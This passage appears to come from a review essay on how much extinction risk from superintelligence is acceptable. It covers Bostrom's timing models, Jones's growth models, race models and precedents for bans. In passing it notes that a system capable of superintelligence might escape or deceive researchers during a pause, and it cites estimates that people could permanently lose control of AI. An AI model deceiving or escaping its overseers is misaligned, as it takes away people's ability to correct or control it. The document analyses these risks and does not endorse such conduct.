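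With a death rate of 0.75% in the formula, the best wait is about ten and a half years instead of zero in the 20% case, and about 20 years instead of 9.4 in the 50% case. The true answers are somewhat lower, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, a more realistic death rate turns some of the recommendations to launch now into waits of several years. It doesn't produce a 46-year wait, because 0.75% is far higher than a background risk of 0.1%.

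### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

The basic model values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Some people care less about benefits the later they come, even apart from the chance of dying first, so Bostrom also tries discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. At 3%, the 1,400 years of life expected after success are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years expected in ordinary life are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, compared with 35 times as much without discounting.

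Applying these rates to the choice between now and never gives the following risk thresholds.

| Yearly discount | Life after success as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing the years after age 1,200 as highly as the next few decades. Someone who discounts future years of life at 3% a year and expects superintelligence to lengthen life without improving it should reject developing it at a 50% risk of extinction if that risk will never fall.

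Discounting also lengthens the best wait in many cases. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. In a few extreme cases the best wait is several centuries, which in practice means never launching, since hardly anyone alive today would live to benefit.

Better lives after success have the opposite effect. If life after success is twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears again. But better lives don't always eliminate the wait. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with a 3% discount rate, people should still wait about three and a half years even if life after success were infinitely good, because at first the chance of reaching that life rises faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

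A large enough improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people don't want to postpone a better life. In the same 50% case, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life doesn't improve, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

The calculations so far assume that, before discounting, a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To allow for this, he raises the total value of a person's life-years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable, and the threshold without discounting falls from 97% to about 93%.

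This adjustment is quite mild. On this scale, doubling one's life makes it about 1.67 times as good, so a person should accept the doubling at any risk of death below 40%. Many people who would turn down the coin flip would surely also turn down a doubling that carried a risk of nearly 40%. Health economists can ask people about lives of ordinary length, but nobody has lived for a thousand years, so extending the same curve that far is a guess. If someone thought the longer life was only twice as good as an ordinary one, their threshold would be 50%.

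The next table adds these changes one at a time to show their effect on the best wait.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With a 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

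The middle column changes little, but the last one ranges from zero to 29 years. When safety progress is slow, the best wait depends heavily on personal values that reasonable people disagree about.

### Who has time to wait

An average also hides sharp conflicts between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the formula uses each person's own life expectancy, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12.7 years and someone with ten years left about four months. Someone with five years left should want an immediate launch.

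Bostrom argues that the best launch date is earlier if we give priority to the worst off. People who are old or seriously ill can't wait for a safer launch, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

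The argument depends on who counts as worst off. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the child has a stronger claim to it merely because the child has lived for fewer years.

A more serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, the best wait would be significantly longer, because a successful launch would bring less benefit and a failed one would mainly harm younger people, who haven't yet had their seventy years. Bostrom replies that long life seems unappealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged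 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health, but much weaker evidence about the value of living for centuries.

Concern for relatives may not change the answer much. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait. But her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, and Bostrom guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

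### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom then divides the time before full deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can deploy superintelligence, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that.

He expects research to be most productive early in Phase 2. During Phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. In Phase 2, they can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that, once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

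If the risk is 50% at the start of Phase 2, it falls to about 26% after 1.3 years, but another five years of progress at 5% a year lowers it only to about 20%. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good and diminishing returns, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years to get the rapid gains and then launch. The best pause is also 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, but it is 6.3 years if the initial risk is 80%.

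This explains the "slow to berth" half of the slogan. The "swift to harbor" half follows when people can also shorten Phase 1. Suppose that superintelligence would normally be ten years away, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to skip the ten years if possible, get the capability immediately, and pause for 1.3 years before launching at a risk of about 26%. Waiting the ten years and then taking the same pause would lower the risk to about 16%, but that reduction isn't worth the wait for people who are aging and dying.

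In this example, following the slogan therefore means accepting a substantially higher chance of extinction in exchange for speed, as well as finishing carefully. The advice can change if the initial risk is very high. When superintelligence is five years away and the initial risk is 80% or more, people gain nothing by shortening Phase 1 and should also pause for at least two years at the end.

The model's rates of progress are all assumptions. It also assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, which matters particularly to critics such as MIRI. Under this assumption, researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence for years without any danger that it will escape or deceive them. If merely having such a system is dangerous, the pause becomes riskier and the case for reaching that point quickly is much weaker. The case also depends on developers being able to pause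 once they get there. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

He does model a world that nearly superintelligent AI has already made more dangerous. If the yearly death rate doubled at the start of Phase 2, the best pause at a 20% initial risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about half a year.

Safety tests also change the plan. In the last of Bostrom's models, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk at the first test is therefore 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Either result is useful evidence, but a dangerous system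 can easily pass once.

Tests let people launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, which differs only in its faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. By the model's standard, testing is better than a fixed date in both scenarios. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on the results.

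### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The case for speed weakens if people can stay alive by other means. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people could expect to live that long. The treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, because a reliable prospect of it would make waiting safer.

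He also calculates the best length for a pause if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 at the start of Phase 2. With a 50% initial risk and a 3% discount rate, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a 1.5% discount rate, it is almost 15 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he models safety research in great detail. The criticism is fair, because the paper's urgency comes from the death toll. Other commenters raised brain preservation, a long shot that Yudkowsky and Soares also mention. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable, but noted that longevity research has been slow so far. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve brains well enough, yet almost nobody uses them.

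By a rough calculation, the best wait in the basic 50% example would grow from 9.4 years to about 17 if doctors preserved everyone who died during the wait and each of these people had an even chance of revival after a successful launch. If very few people used preservation, the best wait would hardly change.

### A 97% chance for everyone or certain death for 97%

One of the sharpest objections on the forum LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. The simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. If, in either case, survivors live for 1,400 years, the average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 years people would have otherwise.

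The commenter thought almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. But anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. So if the second deal is unacceptable, the first must be too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the given assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. And the second deal gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would consider an additional wrong.

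The reply about inequality rests on a real difference, but equality is an odd point in favor of a gamble that would most likely kill everyone. The distinction between killing and allowing people to die is less convincing here, since launching superintelligence is something people do. The commenter also pointed out that launching can be optimal at high risk even under the later models. Under the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32%. The objection shows that expected years of life alone can't settle what risk is acceptable, though Bostrom is right that his model was never meant to settle that.

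### Gambles that earlier generations might have taken

Another commenter applied this reasoning to earlier generations, who were also dying, and usually younger. The commenter argued that if they had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago.

Bostrom answered that governments already take an even narrower view. He said they care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much about people alive today in other countries. He argued that they spend far more on their current citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste, and often leave large debts to later generations. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that universal infertility would horrify almost any politician.

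The critic seems right about this, and Bostrom's answer doesn't address the historical example. The arithmetic is a partial defense, because with 1,400 years to gain and 40 to lose, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 3%. Under the simple model, an alchemist's elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of working would not be worth the risk. But by the same reasoning, a generation that believed its chance was 5% should have taken the gamble, and would probably have ended human history. The minimum chance also falls as the prize grows, so for a million years of life, one in 25,000 would be enough. A person-affecting view without strongly diminishing returns therefore gives people reason to risk everyone's life on unlikely promises of extremely long life.

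### From one moral view to general advice

Critics also accuse Bostrom of stating conclusions that follow only from the person-affecting view as though they held on any view. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom states without any condition that the appropriate comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette. Haggstrom calls the passage that restricts the paper to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions he has nevertheless published. Another commenter expected people to quote the slogan and the surgery comparison as reasons to develop superintelligence quickly and to forget the restrictions.

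Bostrom replied that the restriction is in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People." He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He said that working out what follows from a moral view is ordinary philosophy, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He admitted that people may well misuse the result, and said he has never been good at staying "on message."

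The defense is reasonable up to a point, but the paper's wording makes the misreading easy. In the version on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he writes only that this "becomes plausible." And after saying that he isn't recommending any policy, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. To follow that advice, a reader must first decide that future generations don't matter or that they would want the same thing.

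### What existing people want

The models measure how long and how well existing people live, but even someone who counts only those people has to consider what they want. Haggstrom doubts that most people care only about their own well-being. He doesn't think they would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also wants their consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Other critics mention parents who want their children to grow up, and people who don't want the world to end.

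Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. Another participant in the discussion was more skeptical that the wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change.

To test how much a modest concern for the future would change the results, one commenter reran the basic timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people an expected 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves them with 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter calculated.

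The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of how much good it does. It makes no sense if safety research has stalled. But it shows that people who expect to gain centuries from superintelligence could make its launch much safer for later generations and still expect to live for a thousand years.

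## How much extinction risk economic growth models would accept

Bostrom's 2026 paper measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists more often start with consumption, the goods and services people use, and ask how much risk faster growth in living standards would justify. The usual starting point is *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, published in a journal in 2024.

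In Jones's model, an imaginary planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by about 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, the danger ends and people keep their higher consumption forever. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner chooses the running time T that maximizes:

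Expected value = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year at that level of consumption. Extinction has a value of zero. Another year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as:

v(c) < g/δ

The left side, v(c), is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and that average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

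How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The curvature of the utility function, γ, measures how sharply the benefit falls as consumption rises.

### Two examples

With γ = 1, utility takes the logarithmic form u(c) = 6 + ln c. It starts at 6, and each year of running the AI adds 0.1. The first year is a gain of 1.7%, which is worth a 1% chance of losing everything. Later years add the same 0.1, but people have more to lose. When utility reaches 10, another year would add only 1%, which just matches the risk, so the planner stops. By then the AI has run for 40 years, consumption is 55 times today's, and the chance of having survived is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Expected utility has risen only from 6 to 6.7.

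With γ = 2, the formula is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility again starts at 6 but can never reach 7, however rich people become. The first year raises utility by 1.6%, so it is still worth the risk. But after four and a half years, with consumption up 57%, utility is about 6.36 and another year would add only 1%. The planner stops there, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

Jones gives these results for a yearly risk of 1%:

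| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on, whichever curvature applies. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to never using the AI. Jones calls both yearly figures "completely made up."

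The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people already are. With γ = 2, a planner for people who consume half as much as the average American would run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. A planner for people who consume twice the average would not run it at all. Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk, but only if they would share in the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that cannot buy stakes in the companies that would profit from AI. If they dislike risk enough, they will veto AI development even when its total gains exceed its total losses and the veto itself is costly. The problem disappears if they can buy those stakes to insure themselves against being left behind.

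### More things or more years

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI at a one-time risk of extinction or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or produces a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the risk threshold in each case.

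| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk, because today's utility is already 6 and the maximum is 7. Moving straight from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the maximum, and with the model's discounting, that gradual gain is worth half as much as getting there immediately, which halves the threshold. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) explained this more plainly: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone."

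Longer life doesn't run into this limit. Another century of life is worth a great deal even to someone rich enough to gain little from a second car, and the richer people are, the better the years they gain. Halving the death rate also brings the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, since both keep people alive. In the model, a 1% discount rate and a 1% death rate together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which alone gives a threshold of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, so every threshold in the columns with fewer deaths is above 25%.

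Much of the gap between Jones's low thresholds and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes from different assumptions about medicine and discounting. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring mainly wealth should tolerate only a few percent risk of extinction, unless their utility is close to logarithmic. They can tolerate far more if they expect it to cure aging and don't discount the extra centuries of life.

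In this model, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI halves the death rate, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that large risks can be acceptable even without this effect. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%.

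Both results assume that people who turn AI down will never get the longer lives otherwise. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI could provide them a century later, Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* would apply, and over a very long future the threshold would be close to zero. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a pause to the model and, after a correction to its code, finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

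### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below the threshold may still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. For comparison, the country gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

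In the basic case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. This large expense is worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves. If they also care about as many future people as are alive today, the best share rises to 29.5%.

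The effectiveness of the spending is a guess, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying it and the other uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the basic case, for example, spending nothing would be best if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

With γ = 2, the two papers together imply that humanity should first be willing to spend a large part of its income on lowering a 1% risk, but should accept the risk if it has to, since 1% is well below the 4.9% threshold.

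### Learning before adopting

Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about a new technology's risk of misuse over time and can adopt the technology in some sectors before others. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. The version published in 2024 includes the paradoxical result that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

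An example shows why gradual adoption can help. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a technology is safe and would bring a gain of 10, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would cause an irreversible loss of 100. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 9 − 10, or −1. Suppose instead that society first tries it in a tenth of the economy, and the trial reveals whether it is dangerous. The trial has an expected value of −0.1. Society then adopts the technology everywhere else only if it proves safe, which adds an expected 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Ignoring the time lost, the total expected value is 8.

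This works because a small trial can do only a little damage. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI's researchers believe, a trial in a tenth of the economy would risk the entire loss of 100, and the advantage would disappear. Learning could still help if it came from weaker systems or from research that doesn't involve running the dangerous one.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both ways of learning about a technology. Scaling it up reveals more but can't be undone, while waiting may bring information more safely but postpones the benefits. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning or how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting this speed limit as evidence arrives. Of the policies with that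 guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

In Jones's model, a planner can make the world safe by switching the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question this, because the world already contains nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases. If all technological progress stopped, this background risk would never go away.

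Suppose that at today's pace, humanity will spend 40 years at a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, before better technology makes it safe. Its chance of surviving those 40 years is 82%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous stage lasts only 20 years and the chance rises to 90%. The yearly risk may go up sooner, which would alarm people, but the total risk is lower. If no safe stage ever comes, extinction is eventually certain at either speed.

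Trammell and Aschenbrenner also have an economic reason to expect a safe stage, based on the same diminishing marginal utility that makes Jones's planner cautious. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and one that pollution follows in many accounts of economic development. In one version of the model, the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, that share halves, so the risk is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, or one-half.

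An earlier version of the theory, by Aschenbrenner alone, tied risk to consumption. Thorstad objected that the worst dangers are more likely to come from technology. The newer model answers that objection by linking risk directly to technology, but it still depends on a government that responds sensibly to the danger.

The argument for speed applies best to background risk. Launching superintelligence sooner doesn't lower the transition risk, and raises it if safety research needs time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping progress can lower transition risk by avoiding the dangerous experiments. Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a fixed pace while everything else accelerates, and faster growth can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Speeding up AI alone could have the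 same effect.

The abstract of their December 2025 version says that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took this as support for a much simpler rule, that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" but "is outrun." But the newsletter also quotes a passage from the paper in which running too many experiments at once makes faster growth riskier, so growth can be too fast.

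### Rival developers

All these models have a single planner or a regulator who can set the pace. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Wealth would then do much less to make the world safe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that could destroy them both. If its rival isn't advancing, a firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in its profits is greater than the risk of disaster. A firm that could raise its profits by 10% a year would therefore accept a yearly risk of up to 10%. Jones's planner, offered 10% growth, would refuse any yearly risk above about 1.7%. The planner is more cautious because it values each year of life at six times a year's consumption, whereas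 the firm counts only its lost profits.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, or don't trust each other to act rationally, they may race until disaster is certain. In another paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. They race when the danger is low and may hold each other back when it is high. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their most advanced systems.

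The number of competing firms also affects how much risk they take. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. A risk threshold that is right for a single planner may therefore have little influence on what companies do.

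### Numbers that nobody has measured

In each of these models, the economist assumes the danger instead of deriving it. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), work like Jones's also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Jones's AI dilemma model includes no safety research, so its risk stays the same however carefully people proceed.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on safety research. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and building stronger AI. It must keep the monthly risk below a limit and reach each stage of development no more than a year late, because a rival might overtake it. One solution is to put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow the original development schedule up to a year late. Because its computing power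 quadruples every year, a one-year delay means development needs only an eighth of its computers instead of half, and many of the rest can continue the safety research.

In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of it. The delayed schedule can lower this to 8%, though customers would receive 13% less value over five years. But both the 75% and the assumed productivity of safety research come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If that research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

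## Whether superintelligence can be stopped, and what an attempt risks

A risk threshold compares two outcomes as though someone could simply choose between them. In practice, governments can only try to stop superintelligence, and they may fail. Bostrom has doubted since 2002 that a ban would hold, and that doubt enters the calculation as a probability. Let w be the chance that a ban works, G the gain if it does, and H the harm that the attempt causes if it doesn't. Then:

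Value of attempting a ban = w × G − (1 − w) × H

The attempt is worthwhile when w is greater than H/(G + H).

In the earlier case, launching now has an 80% chance of success and waiting 46 years raises it to 93.6%, so a ban that lasts that long gains 13.6 percentage points. Suppose a ban has only a 10% chance of lasting, and a failed attempt lowers the chance of success by one point because governments waste time and goodwill on it. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 13.6 − 0.9 × 1, or 0.46 points, so people should try even though they will probably fail. If failure instead lowers the chance of success by three points, because the work moves to secretive and less careful developers, the expected result is 1.36 − 2.7, a loss of 1.34 points. People should then try only if the ban has a better than 18% chance of lasting.

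Many attempts would partly work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ban holds, a 30% chance that it restrains only some developers, and a 60% chance that it has no effect. If the partial ban slows everyone a little and adds two points, the attempt is worth 1.96 points. If careful developers stop while reckless ones continue, and this subtracts five points, the attempt is worth −0.14. The effect of a partial ban can therefore matter more than the chance that the ban holds.

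So calling a ban infeasible doesn't settle whether to try. Even a 1% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile if failure does no harm. But for someone who counts only existing people, G is negative in this example, because a 46-year ban shortens those people's expected lives even if it works. A higher chance of success then makes the attempt worse.

### Technologies that people have held back

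Past cases give some idea of how large w might be. The features that matter most are how much money the technology could make, how easily others can detect a violation, and how much harm a few violations would do.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, yet it secretly expanded its weapons program in the same decade, behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Cheating was hard to detect because the convention had no inspectors and a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons plant. Advanced AI is currently easier to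 detect, because training it takes huge data centers that use a great deal of electricity. But it is harder to control because it has great commercial value, while germ weapons had almost none. A ban on superintelligence would also have to be more reliable, because the world survived nearly two decades of large-scale cheating on germ weapons but, if MIRI is right, would not survive one successful violation of such a ban.

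The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent because the ozone-destroying chemicals it restricts were commercially valuable. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. But manufacturers could sell substitutes, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. Violations also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again, and the violations only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, and narrow AI systems could provide only some of the benefits expected from superintelligence.

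Human cloning has been possible in principle since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries prohibit it, though the United States has no federal ban, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. The danger of the procedure and the very low demand for it explain this restraint better than fear of detection does, since a small clinic could probably clone someone unnoticed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break a related taboo by editing the genes of embryos. He announced the babies' births in 2018 and went to prison for the experiment. A breach like his harms a few people, whereas a breach of an AI ban might endanger everyone.

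Mirror bacteria resemble superintelligence most closely in how much damage a single breach could do. They would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so they might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could spread uncontrollably, and urged researchers not to make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had been working toward making them, but they were giving up little, since chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell, and nobody was likely to succeed for at least a decade. For the same reasons, the restraint has not really been tested yet. If the technique becomes easy, a violation in an ordinary laboratory would be hard to detect.

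| Technology | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Tolerance of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very low | Poor | Some |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | High, but with substitutes | Good | High |
| Human cloning | Low | Poor | High |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Poor | Almost none |
| Superintelligence | Enormous | Good while training needs large data centers | Almost none, if MIRI is right |

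None of these technologies both had enormous commercial value and needed a ban with almost no breaches. The precedents therefore give little reason to expect a permanent ban on superintelligence to hold. They give more reason to expect a temporary ban to hold, particularly while breaches remain easy to detect.

### Grace's case for trying to slow down

In December 2022, when few people working on AI safety took slowing down AI seriously, the researcher Katja Grace argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. Researchers can decline to do dangerous work, companies can hold systems back, and governments can regulate, all without worldwide agreement. She thought people had given up because they tended to picture a single world authority stopping everyone, which seemed hopeless.

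Grace also denied that valuable technologies always get built as soon as possible. Her examples included nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Most of her examples were delayed rather than permanently abandoned, and a rival could adopt most of them without endangering anyone else. They show that ordinary caution can slow even very useful inventions, which is enough to support her argument but not to show that a permanent ban would work.

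She also questioned the assumption that an arms race is unavoidable. Winning doesn't help a country if the superintelligence it builds kills its own people. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at 100, staying as they are at 60, living under the other's superintelligence at 20, and extinction at 0, and any launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If its rival stops, a country gets 60 by stopping too and only 50 by racing. If its rival races, a country gets 30 by racing too, assuming an even chance of winning, and only 10 by stopping. Each country should therefore stop if it trusts the other to stop, and race if it doesn't.

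At a 20% risk, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 80, so both countries will race whatever the other does. An agreement then needs penalties as well as trust. Much depends on what governments believe about the danger and whether they can check on their rivals.

### The agreement that MIRI proposes

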